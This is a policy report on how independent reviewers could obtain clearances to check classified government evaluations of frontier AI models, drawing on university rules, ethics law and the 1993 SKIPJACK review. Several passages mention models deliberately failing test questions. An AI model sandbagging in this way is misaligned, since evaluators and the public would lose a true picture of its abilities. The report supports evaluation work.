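Reviewers would need roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory to hold a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, if each parameter took up one byte. The model would fit on one Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips and 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, with some space left for the text it is processing. If each parameter took two bytes, the reviewers would need two servers. White-box tests can require still more memory because they record the model's internal activity. Developers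 rarely publish the size of their leading models, so an evaluator would have to ask before planning the room.

One such server draws up to about 14 kilowatts and gives off about as much heat as nine household space heaters, so an ordinary office would need new wiring and cooling to run it.

Time can also be a constraint. If the reviewers asked the model 1,000 questions ten times each, and every answer ran to 20,000 tokens (word fragments), the test would take about 28 hours on a server producing 2,000 tokens a second in total. Running 200 long cyber tasks ten times each, at a million tokens per attempt, would take more than 11 days at the same speed. The cyber tasks would also need practice targets and software tools inside the secure system, where reviewers couldn't simply download a missing tool.

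The developer would also have to let a copy of the model's weights leave its own systems, and few developers would want it in a small nonprofit's office. A government site or an existing classified cloud service is therefore the most realistic place for the test. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified environments, so reviewers could bring their methods there.

Reviewers may be able to avoid the problem if only the scoring is classified. They could run unclassified questions on the developer's ordinary systems, then take the answers into a secure room and compare them with intelligence on what real attackers can do. They would then need no AI chips in the room.

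### What the reviewer agrees to keep secret

Before the reviewer sees any classified information, she signs Standard Form 312 (SF 312), the government's nondisclosure agreement, in front of a witness. If she refuses, the nonprofit must deny her access and report the refusal.

The agreement has no end date, so it still applies after she leaves the job. She accepts that she can lose her clearance and be prosecuted for unauthorised disclosure, and that the government can claim any money she makes from it. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an authorised official before disclosing it. The agreement preserves her legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

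The contract also bars a contractor from passing one agency's classified information to another agency without specific permission. Reviewers who found an alarming result while working for CAISI would need that permission before taking it to the NSA. They could explain the result to the developer's engineers only if the engineers had clearances and CAISI's contract allowed it. Otherwise, the people best placed to fix the model might learn only that it had failed.

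Classified knowledge can also restrict a reviewer's other research. A researcher who has read the government's test questions must make sure her own public test doesn't resemble them, even if she thought of a similar question years earlier. An organization could reduce the problem by assigning classified reviews and public test design to different people, though a team of four would have few people left for each task.

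### Getting permission to publish

An evaluator faces two kinds of review before it publishes. The first comes with the contract and covers even unclassified information about the classified work. The evaluator must submit the material to the office named in its contract, along with the approximate release date and the planned outlet. The regulation sets no deadline for the office to reply.

Unless the agency forbids it, the evaluator can announce some facts without approval, including the contract's existence, its general subject and usually its value. It could therefore tell the public that it was reviewing a model for the government, but not what it had found.

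The second kind, prepublication review, applies to the individual. The agreement for sensitive compartmented information requires a signer to submit any writing that might draw on that information, and the government promises an answer within 30 working days. SF 312, a separate agreement, does not require her to submit every article.

Prepublication review has sometimes taken far longer. The CIA spent 11 months reviewing a book by Melvin Goodman, one of its former analysts. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted his memoir at the end of December 2019. The official reviewing it concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information, but the White House withheld approval and began another review. The Justice Department sued Bolton in June. Goodman and four other former officials challenged the review system in court, and a federal appeals court upheld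 the system in 2021.

Those were whole books by people who had held sensitive posts, so a ten-page summary of a model test should be much easier to check. But even a three-month delay could make the summary useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

Reviewers can limit the damage by planning two documents from the start, a full classified report for the agency and a short public summary. GAO regularly releases public versions of its classified reports. The reviewers would mark each paragraph of the full report according to the agency's classification guide and draft the summary from the unclassified paragraphs. The agency would still have to check the summary, because several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined.

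| Subject | Classified report | Possible public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Full text and the model's answers | Subject area and approximate number |
| Result | Exact score and threshold | Whether the model crossed the threshold |
| Effort to draw out the model's abilities | Full methods and transcripts | Methods in general terms and time spent |
| Signs that the model failed on purpose | The evidence, question by question | The reviewers' conclusion and confidence |
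| Disagreement with the agency | Detailed reasons | The fact that they disagreed |

The agency decides how much of the right-hand column to allow. An evaluator has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask for an agreed template, a deadline for the agency's answer and a promise to remove only information that is classified or otherwise legally protected. It should also ask for permission to say publicly that it finished a review and, if the agency refuses to release the summary, to say that too.

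## Why university researchers rarely qualify

An evaluator can negotiate publication terms with an agency, but many universities will not, because their policies rule out research they cannot publish freely. A university that does want classified work has to involve its president and trustees in the clearance process, even if only one laboratory will have access to classified information.

### Fundamental research and NSDD-189

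Universities can insist on openness partly because of National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Those results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the information and may not impose a lesser restriction unless a statute provides for one.

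The directive drew on a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to the loss. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in a 2008 memorandum, according to the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a glossary entry updated in 2025, still takes its definition from NSDD-189.

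An agency must decide whether to classify a project before funding it, so a professor with an ordinary federal grant to test models for deception can normally expect to publish. Agencies must also review their grants periodically for potential classification, and a project can become classified after it has started. If that happens, the University of California's *Performance of Classified Research*, a manual chapter the university marks as largely obsolete, lets a campus end the agreement. In AI research, classification partway through a project seems most likely when the work tests models' answers about nuclear weapons.

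NSDD-189 protects the information that researchers produce but gives them no right to information the government already holds, so it does not help a professor who wants to read a Secret test set.

Universities also keep their research open because export controls exempt fundamental research, which lets foreign students work in most laboratories without a licence. An MIT faculty committee warned that any formal restriction on sharing results removes the exemption, and that even a handshake agreement with a sponsor could do so (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, *In the Public Interest*, 2002). A professor who informally let an agency approve her papers might therefore create a legal problem for her students.

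### What five universities allow

Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Maryland are all strong in AI and generally keep classified research out of their academic departments, but they differ in what they allow instead.

| University | Classified research in departments | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | No | Limited access to controlled information that is peripheral to a project |
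| MIT | No, unless the provost approves | Work at Lincoln Laboratory or another off-campus site |
| Carnegie Mellon | No | Work in a semi-autonomous unit |
| Berkeley | No systemwide ban, but the University of California's practice is to refuse | Off-campus work and consulting |
| Maryland | No, unless the president approves | Off-campus work and independent consulting |

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, bans any research programme that requires secrecy. A programme counts as secret if its funding documents are not freely publishable, if a sponsor is likely to delay publication by more than 90 days, or if a team member without access to confidential data could not participate fully in the intellectual work.

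Stanford makes a narrow exception for information under national security controls. One investigator on a team may use this information if the others can participate fully without it and nobody expects lasting restrictions on the results. A project to design public cyber tests might qualify if one member attended classified briefings on real attackers. A project to score a model against a Secret test set would not qualify, because the classified questions are central to the work.

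Even the briefings might not lead to a clearance. Stanford allows access to classified information only when it is peripheral to the research, but the NISPOM treats a contract as classified only when the work requires access. DCSA may therefore decide that a briefing Stanford permits is not necessary enough to justify a clearance.

MIT has kept classified research off its main campus as far as possible since the late 1960s, according to MIT News. The provost can approve exceptions, but Chan and colleagues found that no provost had done so between 1975 and 2002. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre away from the campus. The laboratory holds a Top Secret facility clearance, according to its *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019).

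Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) is meant to reconcile open departments with professors' freedom to choose their own topics. It confines classified research to semi-autonomous units outside the academic departments, and names the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute as such units. Professors can join such work only as consultants or by taking formal leave from their departments. The university expects classified projects to remain a small fraction of the research in any unit.

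The University of California's manual has no systemwide ban on classified research and leaves the decision to each campus, including Berkeley. In practice, according to a resolution of its Academic Senate, the university has refused to do classified research on its campuses because it expects faculty research to be publishable.

The University System of Maryland's *Policy on Classified and Proprietary Work* (2017) bans federal classified work on every campus but permits it at off-campus sites. A campus president can grant an exception in "highly unusual circumstances", after considering the national interest, the effect on students and whether the professors involved understand the risk to their careers. The campus must report each exception to the system's chancellor, who reports to the governing board. In June 2026, the Baltimore campus approved a procedure for requesting waivers.

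Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) is stricter than most of these. It prohibits research that requires university staff to hold clearances, and research agreements that let a sponsor exclude particular people or groups. A contract that sent Harvard professors to a government office to read a test classified Secret would break the first rule, even if no classified document came to campus.

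University researchers may be unable to read even an unclassified version of the government's evidence. Chan and colleagues recommended that MIT accept no documents marked "sensitive" or "no foreign nationals" on campus. If a university follows that advice, its researchers could read a public summary of a model test, but not a more detailed unclassified report that the agency had restricted to US citizens.

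### Presidents and trustees

A facility clearance applies to a legal entity, so a university cannot usually get one for its computer science department alone. The university's president would normally be the senior management official, with the same duties as the nonprofit's executive director. *How to Become a Cleared Facility* (Millsaps, Fields and Allen, 2022), a briefing for universities by two university officials and a DCSA specialist, says this official must also complete security training and report foreign travel and contacts. That is a lot to ask of a president who also runs a hospital or raises money abroad, especially for a four-person AI review.

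A university's list of key management personnel, like a nonprofit's, probably covers the whole board. Universities therefore clear a small group of trustees and officials and exclude the others. In 2002 the government required only 15 people on MIT's main campus to hold clearances, according to Chan and colleagues. They were the president, the provost, the vice presidents and the executive committee of the Corporation, MIT's governing board.

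Under the University of California's manual, the regents, president and other senior officials had to hold Secret clearances unless the university formally excluded them. One official who was neither cleared nor excluded could have disqualified every campus from classified Defense Department research. The president's office held a Secret clearance, and no campus could hold a higher one for Defense Department work. The office would therefore have needed a Top Secret clearance before Berkeley could conduct a Top Secret review for the department.

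A university with a large board can use the same exclusion resolution as the nonprofit. The resolution's statement about influence is easier to make about one trustee in 40 than about one director in seven, but the university would have to revise the resolution as trustees join and leave.

Millsaps and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid clearing the campus for on-site work:

- **Using the sponsor's site.** The university would not need to store classified material, but it would still need a facility clearance.
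- **A joint appointment.** The sponsor would clear the professor as a member of its own staff.
- **A separate legal entity.** A company, foundation or nonprofit with enough financial and legal independence from the university would hold the clearance.

The separate entity could have a small board of people willing to be cleared. But if the university controlled it, the rules on parent organisations would apply.

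Cost is another obstacle, because a university that stores classified material needs dedicated space, security staff and possibly a classified computer system. Millsaps and colleagues warn that classified projects often can't share the same space and that the programme may bring in no revenue.

### How many universities hold clearances

There seems to be no official public count of universities with facility clearances. Millsaps and colleagues reported in 2022 that 45% of the members of the Association of University Export Control Officers accepted only fundamental research. The other 55% may include universities that accept confidential company projects or export-controlled research but refuse classified work, so they can't all be assumed to be cleared.

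*Senate Bill 16-17-06* (2016), a University of Maryland Senate review of restricted research, reports a survey of other large research universities. Michigan reported 24 requests for projects with publication restrictions over five years and had approved them all. But it accepted no classified research, because it had applied for the necessary approval and did not yet have it. Illinois had a separate office for classified projects and had built a dedicated facility around June 2016.

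A university can have many more cleared professors than its own clearance programme suggests. Chan and colleagues estimated that as many as 75 MIT professors held clearances in 2002. All but a few, who worked with Lincoln Laboratory, held them through other organisations, such as the Department of Energy and the Air Force.

### A professor at a cleared university

Suppose a computer science professor studies scheming at a university with a Secret facility clearance. The university obtained the clearance for its ocean engineers' classified Navy contract. She learns that CAISI has tested a model on Secret questions and wants to check whether the model failed some on purpose.

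The university cannot start a clearance for her on that basis. Her own grant is unclassified, and the Navy contract does not involve language models, so neither gives her a need for access.

A researcher could instead offer to advise CAISI as an outside consultant, but her university might not sponsor the clearance. Under the University of California's manual, for example, the university normally won't sponsor clearances for professors' outside consulting, so the agency or company that wants the advice must do it. The University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* likewise makes researchers responsible for obtaining any clearance they need for off-campus work.

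She would be in a much better position if CAISI wanted her help. Its contracting office could offer the university a classified agreement, which would establish the need for access. The university's existing clearance would then be an advantage over the hypothetical nonprofit, because it would satisfy Commerce's rule on classified awards. She would still need her own clearance, and the university would have to decide whether its research policy allowed the work.

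Chan and colleagues wanted MIT to make it easier for professors to advise the government by holding clearances for those who needed them. In 2002, a new clearance could take up to 18 months, too long for a professor to respond when the government suddenly needed advice. But the current rule against keeping a cache of cleared employees would stop a university from clearing professors just in case.

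### Students and academic careers

The professor would probably have to do the review without her doctoral students. Foreign students generally can't get clearances, and American students would gain little academically. Stanford and Maryland refuse secret theses. Carnegie Mellon gives no academic credit for restricted work and requires written notice of this before a student joins a project. Chan and colleagues recommended that no MIT thesis require a clearance or depend on access to classified material.

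Restricted research can also hurt the careers of younger academics. Carnegie Mellon does not consider research in promotion decisions if it is restricted or unavailable for public review. If the sponsor later releases the work, it can count only towards future decisions. Stanford excludes scholarship unless every member of its Advisory Board can examine it. Maryland's criteria for promotion and tenure exclude unpublished restricted research, according to The Diamondback, the university's student newspaper.

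An assistant professor could therefore spend a semester finding a serious flaw in a government test and have nothing to show a tenure committee. This matters less for tenured professors, but postdocs and doctoral students may know the newest testing methods best. If the agency agreed in advance to a public paper on the reviewers' general methods, the work would be less of a setback to their careers.

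Some students do well under restrictions. The appendices to the University of Maryland Senate review include interviews with two Michigan graduate students who worked on aircraft-engine materials for General Electric. Both found the restrictions manageable, and one thought the project was excellent for finding an industrial job. The company took at least eight weeks to review that student's work before release, and other students on the project had more trouble publishing. The same student received no training in handling restricted material, and the team later found that it had been storing data incorrectly.

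Two students are not much evidence, and their projects were confidential and export-controlled rather than classified. Rules on publication and storage are much tighter for classified projects, where the team's storage mistake would have been a security violation.

### Openness and public service

Most arguments against classified research on campus concern its effects on people who don't do it. Chan and colleagues argued that MIT would have to divide its campus between people with access and people without it. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own professors' work. Foreign colleagues could not enter some laboratories, and the government would be more likely to classify a student's thesis partway through. Unclassified papers might also face review because one co-author did classified work.

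The committee also thought secrecy would make the science worse, because other researchers could not check or repeat the results. It concluded that closing part of the campus would ultimately harm national security by slowing progress in other fields. University of Pennsylvania leaders took a similar view in a statement quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Committee reaffirms school research policy* (2003), writing that academic freedom "must never be sacrificed for the sake of doing classified research on our campus".

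The main argument for allowing classified research on campus is that universities have expertise the government needs. MIT developed radar systems in a secret campus laboratory during the Second World War, and the staff later published much of what they learned in 28 volumes. Academic freedom can also support classified research, because a ban stops willing professors from working on problems they consider important. Carnegie Mellon uses separate units to try to respect that choice while keeping its departments open.

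Universities don't always agree on whether moving the work off campus is enough. When Maryland's provost proposed an institute for restricted research, an economics professor questioned whether such work was appropriate even off campus, The Diamondback reported. The director of the university's cybersecurity centre asked whether the institute would take resources from computer science.

The MIT report's most relevant argument for AI reviewers is that classified programmes can decline in quality without rigorous scrutiny from qualified outsiders. Chan and colleagues wanted professors to provide that scrutiny, and a classified AI benchmark is one programme that could benefit from it.

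The objections to secret laboratories are also weaker for a short review. A professor who spends two weeks at a government site does not divide the campus or put a student's thesis at risk. Universities could keep their bans on classified research in departments and still make it easier for professors to do this work elsewhere, for example by granting leave and recognising the service without requiring a tenure committee to read the results.

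The MIT committee recommended that MIT offer its facilities and expertise for classified work on campus when the country urgently needed them for something other than research. The work would last a short period, with a fixed end date, and need the provost's permission. The committee's examples included forensic analysis of biological materials. An urgent check on a dangerous AI model might also qualify.

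## Giving the reviewer a government appointment

An agency can bring a reviewer into government for a few days or a few years. She still needs a personnel clearance, but her usual employer doesn't need a facility clearance, because she sees the classified material while working for the agency. The professor who wanted to check CAISI's test could do this even if her university bans classified research, as long as it lets her do outside work or take leave.

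### How an agency clears someone directly

The NISPOM covers classified information that the government releases to private organisations, and it leaves two openings for individuals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it does not limit an agency's authority to give access to any person the agency designates, provided the information is under that agency's control. Consultants to a contracting agency are also outside the programme, and the agency decides on their eligibility under its own procedures. (A consultant to a cleared contractor, by contrast, counts as one of the contractor's employees.)

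If its reviewer held a government appointment, the hypothetical nonprofit would not need a sponsor, and DCSA would not examine its seven directors or its foreign donor. The nonprofit would also avoid the yearly cost of a security programme.

The reviewer herself must still meet the usual three conditions for access, and a non-citizen would have little more chance of getting it than under the NISPOM.

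The agency's authority also covers only its own information. Commerce could show an appointed reviewer a Secret test set that CAISI had written. If she needed to see the NSA's cyber benchmark, the NSA would have to agree to share it or appoint her itself.

An appointment would also partly answer the senators' question about independent experts and the classified benchmarking. Agencies would not need a new law because they already have several suitable legal authorities.

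### Four forms of appointment

The forms overlap. In particular, "special government employee" is a category in ethics law, and many consultants and committee members fall into it.

| Form | Who qualifies | Who pays | How long | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Anyone the agency has authority to appoint for short or occasional work | The agency, or nobody | Up to 130 days in any 365 | Most federal rules, some in a lighter form |
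| Expert or consultant | Someone with specialist knowledge the agency needs | The agency, usually by the day | Up to a year at a time, or occasional days | The lighter rules if the work stays within 130 days |
| Personnel detail | Career staff of a university or an eligible nonprofit | The agency, the home employer or both | Up to two years, with a possible two-year extension | The rules for ordinary federal employees |
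| Advisory committee member | Someone the agency picks for a formal committee | Often travel costs only | Depends on the committee | The lighter rules for most independent experts |

The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) limits the first category to 130 days of actual or expected government work in any 365-day period, or 26 five-day weeks. If each model took three weeks to review, one person could review eight models a year within the limit.

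Agencies usually hire experts and consultants under section 3109 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. It lets an agency skip competitive hiring, but only if an appropriation or another law authorises the agency to use it. The daily rate normally can't exceed the top of the main civil service pay scale, which may be well below what an AI company would pay the same person. The section also allows contracts with organisations of experts, but if the agency hires the nonprofit instead of the individual, the nonprofit again needs a facility clearance.

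A detail suits longer work, such as designing a classified test and running it on each new model. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some other organisations. According to the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency can arrange a detail by written agreement without central approval. The two employers negotiate how to split the cost, and the one that benefits more should normally pay the larger share. The work can be full-time, part-time or occasional. If a professor has to give up consulting income, the agency may count that income as part of her academic pay, which could matter a lot to someone who advises technology companies.

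The reviewer must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with her home employer. Students who work as research or teaching assistants are ineligible, so a professor could not bring the doctoral student who built her testing software.

Accredited universities qualify for IPA assignments automatically, but a nonprofit needs certification from the borrowing agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), one of the nonprofit's principal functions must be to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services "to governments or universities concerned with public management". An evaluator that regularly advises government offices on how to test models would have a better case than one that works almost entirely for AI developers, which might not qualify.

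To apply for certification, the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, proof of its tax status and evidence of its activities. If the agency refuses, the nonprofit can ask the Office of Personnel Management to reconsider. Certification is permanent, and other agencies may accept it, so a second detail should be easier to arrange than the first.

A borrowed reviewer may stay on her employer's payroll or take a temporary federal appointment. Managers at the two organisations are supposed to initiate the assignment for the benefit of both, so a reviewer who wants to see a particular test can't nominate herself. Either organisation may end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible.

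Advisory committees are better suited to making judgements than to hands-on testing. A committee could advise the NSA on whether its threshold for a covered frontier model is sensible, but it would be awkward to organise weeks of work with model transcripts through one. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires these committees to have a charter and a balanced membership. Their meetings are normally open to the public, though an agency can close sessions that cover classified information.

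Committee members can serve either as independent experts or as representatives of an interest group. Experts are usually special government employees. Representatives are not government employees, so the main conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to them. As a result, a developer's representative can face lighter rules than a nonprofit reviewer on the same committee. The reasoning is that everyone knows the representative is there to promote the developer's interests.

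### When AI developers pay the reviewer's employer

The most serious conflict rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that government employees may not work personally and substantially on a particular matter if they know it will directly and predictably affect the finances of an outside organisation that employs them. The ban also covers organisations where they serve as directors or trustees. It applies even if the organisation is a nonprofit or the position is unpaid.

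The ban applies to special government employees as well as ordinary ones. It also applies to people on detail, whom the U.S. Code treats as agency employees for this purpose.

Developer funding does not automatically disqualify a reviewer. Suppose a developer pays the hypothetical nonprofit $1 million a year, an eighth of its income, and CAISI wants one of the nonprofit's reviewers to examine that developer's latest model. If the fee is fixed and the government's test can't affect it, she can probably take part. But if the developer will pay for a second round of testing only once the model is on sale, a government finding that delayed the release would cost her employer money, so Section 208 would probably keep her off the review. The conflict would be even clearer if CAISI asked her to help decide whether to buy the nonprofit's own tests.

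A separate impartiality rule covers cases that section 208 does not. A government employee should not work on a matter involving her current employer, or one she left within the past year, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. The agency can authorise her to take part anyway. A researcher who left a developer in March 2027 might therefore need the agency's permission to test its models before March 2028.

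A reviewer's personal finances can also limit what she may work on, especially in a field where people often move between developers, universities and evaluators. The Section 208 ban applies if a former employer still owes her a bonus that depends on its profits, or if her spouse owns shares in a developer that the review would affect. If her spouse has only a fixed salary from the developer, the ban covers only matters that would affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits. A bonus of more than $10,000 from a former employer can, in some circumstances, bar the reviewer from matters involving that employer for two years.

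Taking leave from the nonprofit would not remove the conflict. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Right of Re-Employment as a Financial Interest under 18 U.S.C. § 208* (1979) concludes that an agreement to return after a leave of absence is an arrangement for future employment. The employee can resolve the conflict by giving up the right to return, but few people would do that for a three-week review.

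A reviewer on detail doesn't have that choice, because her assignment ends automatically if she leaves her home employer. The Office of Personnel Management also advises that the agreement should guarantee her a job to go back to. Keeping her job makes a detail attractive to her, but it also ties her to her employer's financial interests for as long as the detail lasts. Details therefore best suit evaluators that take no money from developers.

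An agency can waive the ban in writing if it decides the financial interest is too small to affect the person's work. For independent experts on an advisory committee, it can also waive the ban if it decides that its need for them outweighs the conflict. Agencies may have to use these waivers often, because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models are the most likely to have developers as clients.

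Two more rules affect who should go and who should pay:

- **Outside pay.** Section 209 forbids outsiders to pay ordinary federal employees for their government work. It does not apply to special government employees, so the nonprofit could keep paying a reviewer during a short appointment. A reviewer on detail can receive her normal salary under the assignment agreement, but a donor could not add a bonus for taking the job.
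- **Dealing with the government.** A person on detail generally can't represent her home employer before a federal agency, even without pay. The limits on special government employees are narrower, but they tighten after 60 days' service in a year. The nonprofit should therefore avoid sending the person who negotiates its government grants.

### The SKIPJACK review

In 1993, NIST invited outside experts to examine a cipher classified Secret, and the government let them publish their conclusions. This is a useful precedent for AI, partly because NIST now houses CAISI.

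On 16 April 1993, President Clinton announced a plan to put an encryption chip called Clipper into telephones and other devices. The chip would protect conversations from eavesdroppers, but two government bodies would each hold half of a key that investigators with legal authority could use to decrypt them. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, SKIPJACK, and classified it. Some cryptographers suspected that the cipher was weak or contained a "trap door". To reassure them, Clinton directed that "respected experts from outside the government" examine it and report publicly.

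Gomes (1993) reported in the San Jose Mercury News article *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that NIST invited 11 experts. They had to agree to obtain a security clearance and to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of the computer company Amperif.

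Some of them already had ties to the government or the project. Sandia is a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, and Kent already knew some of the NSA's ciphers for classified data. Maher was working on an AT&T telephone that used the chip. If an agency appointed an AT&T employee to do such a review today, section 208 would be an obvious concern, because a bad result could hurt the company's sales. The group's report describes the five as outsiders and mentions no government appointments, so the legal basis for their access is unclear.

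Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) published *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on 28 July, 37 days after they began. They first met on 21–23 June at a research centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, then worked individually, and met again on 19–21 July.

The reviewers had extensive access to SKIPJACK. Its designer gave them a complete description and explained the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break it described the attempts and the results. NSA staff then helped Denning program and run tests on a Cray supercomputer at the agency. Kent compared SKIPJACK with the NSA's other ciphers, and Tuchman studied how well the chips resisted attempts to take them apart and copy the design.

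They reached three conclusions:

- Attackers would not be able to break SKIPJACK by trying every key for the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk of a shortcut that would break it faster.
- The cipher would remain strong even if its design became public, although the government had other reasons to keep it secret.

The first conclusion is based on key length. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public cipher. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so SKIPJACK had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for trying every SKIPJACK key to cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

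The second conclusion depended much more on trust. Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests and found, for example, that SKIPJACK's output looked random and that differential cryptanalysis, which compares how pairs of similar messages change under encryption, worked no faster than trying every key.

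Critics objected to the review before it was over. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold a competing encryption system, told Gomes that the experts would see only part of Clipper and that there were "a million other places" to intercept messages. In June, CPSR (1993), an advocacy group of computer professionals, had made a related complaint to Congress about a separate White House review of cryptography policy, objecting to secret meetings, nondisclosure agreements and limits on what the scientists could publish.

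Bidzos had a commercial motive, but he was right about the review's scope. The five reviewers had looked at parts of the wider system, but their July 1993 report covered only the cipher and left the rest for a later one. In 1994 Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used only public material to find a flaw in another part of the system. Each encrypted message carried a field that let investigators recover its key. Blaze showed that a user could forge the field so that the receiving device accepted it but investigators could not use it. A panel of the ACM (1994), a professional society for computing, thought the forgery would work for email but probably not for the secure telephones then on sale.

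The ACM panel, which included two of the reviewers, also said the SKIPJACK review was limited in scope and short of time. Some experts in industry and universities still distrusted a secret cipher that the public could not test.

The public had to wait almost five years to check the findings. The government declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first analysis, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), the next day, after several hours' work. SKIPJACK scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) showed how to break a 31-round version faster than by trying every key. The attack does not break the full cipher, so it did not overturn the 1993 conclusion.

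A five-week review of a classified AI benchmark could probably achieve something similar. Reviewers could check how officials wrote the questions, rerun part of the test and publish an overall judgement. They would have less time to search for unexpected flaws, and outsiders might be unable to check their judgement for years. The benchmark could also go out of date long before it was declassified, so a public check might come too late to affect decisions about the models it tested.

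### Hiring reviewers at the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has brought outside expertise into the government's permanent staff. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. It argues that state evaluators can use national security information that others lack. For example, working out how a model might contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive details about methods and the people who might use them.

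A permanent team can also keep pace with model releases more easily. The institute aims to complete its lightest tests, including quality checks and reporting, in one to two weeks, while its most intensive tests can take several weeks. An outsider who applied for vetting when the model arrived would not be cleared in time for any of these tests.

British departments can also take people on secondment. Like an American detail, this lets a university researcher work in government for a fixed period, for example on a classified evaluation, and then return to her academic job.

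In Britain, too, people can't apply for national security vetting without a sponsor, which is usually the department or approved company that wants to give them sensitive work. A government vetting service then carries out the checks. For staff who join the institute, the government is both the employer and the sponsor. An American reviewer who joined CAISI would be in much the same position, and neither country would have to vet the evaluation organization she came from.

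The institute cites its independence from developers as a reason to trust its results, since it can choose which risks to test and has no commercial interest in the outcome. But its staff work for the government, so however skilled they are, they are less convincing judges of a government test than outsiders would be.

### The limits of clearing only the person

Suppose CAISI appoints one of the nonprofit's four reviewers for 40 days to examine a model's answers to a test classified Secret. She finds signs that the model failed some questions on purpose. She can tell the officials in charge, but not the nonprofit's executive director or the other three reviewers.

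This makes her much less useful as an evaluator. Her colleagues can't check her reading of the transcripts or rerun her analysis. The nonprofit can't endorse the result, because nobody there with authority to approve it has seen the evidence. If CAISI later describes her findings too favourably, she may be the only outsider who knows, and her nondisclosure agreement may prevent her from explaining what is wrong. She could publish only what the agency allowed after reviewing her text.

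The agency also chooses the reviewer, and officials may prefer people they already know or people who are unlikely to embarrass them. Experts can decline too, as more than half of those NIST invited in 1993 did. If the most sceptical people refuse a clearance or a publication limit, the remaining group will look more confident than the field as a whole.

Who chooses the question may matter even more. CAISI could ask a reviewer whether it had scored a model's answers correctly, and she could truthfully say yes, even if the questions were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Similarly, the SKIPJACK reviewers reported favourably on the cipher, but their report gave the public no information about the flaw that Blaze later found elsewhere in the system.

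An agency that wanted a credible review could give up some of this control. It could let an outside body, such as the National Academies, nominate the reviewers, and choose several from different evaluators so they could check one another's work. It could publish the question before they started and promise a public finding, as the president did in 1993. It could also let the reviewers look beyond the question and record any disagreement with officials.

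Colleagues without clearances can help with the unclassified part of the work. When Denning tested SKIPJACK, she used suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not one of the five reviewers. The nonprofit's other three reviewers could write a list of checks for detecting deliberate failure for their colleague to take into the classified room.

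## Working through an organisation that is already cleared

A reviewer with a government appointment usually joins the agency whose test she is checking. She can be a little more independent of that agency by working for a private host that already has a facility clearance and a classified contract. The host requests her personnel clearance and provides the secure room. As with a government appointment, DCSA has no reason to look into her usual employer.

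### Consulting for a cleared contractor

The hypothetical nonprofit's most likely sponsor was a cleared contractor that needed help detecting when a model deliberately fails a test classified Secret. Instead of subcontracting the work, the contractor could hire one of the nonprofit's four reviewers as a consultant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she would count as the contractor's employee for security purposes. The contractor could request a clearance for her, up to the level of its own facility clearance, if she needed access for that contract.

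The contractor must pay the reviewer directly. If it pays the nonprofit for her time, she is a subcontractor's employee, so the contractor may not request a clearance for her and the nonprofit would need its own facility clearance. She would probably have to consult in her spare time or on unpaid leave, and it would be safest if none of the fee went to the nonprofit.

The contractor must also use her services itself, so it could not take her on as a favour to CAISI and let CAISI direct her work.

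She may see classified information away from the contractor's premises only on authorised visits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Visits and meetings*, contractors must keep these visits to a minimum and approve one only if its purpose requires classified information. A visit to an agency's secure room to watch the Secret test run would probably qualify, but one to discuss testing methods in general would not.

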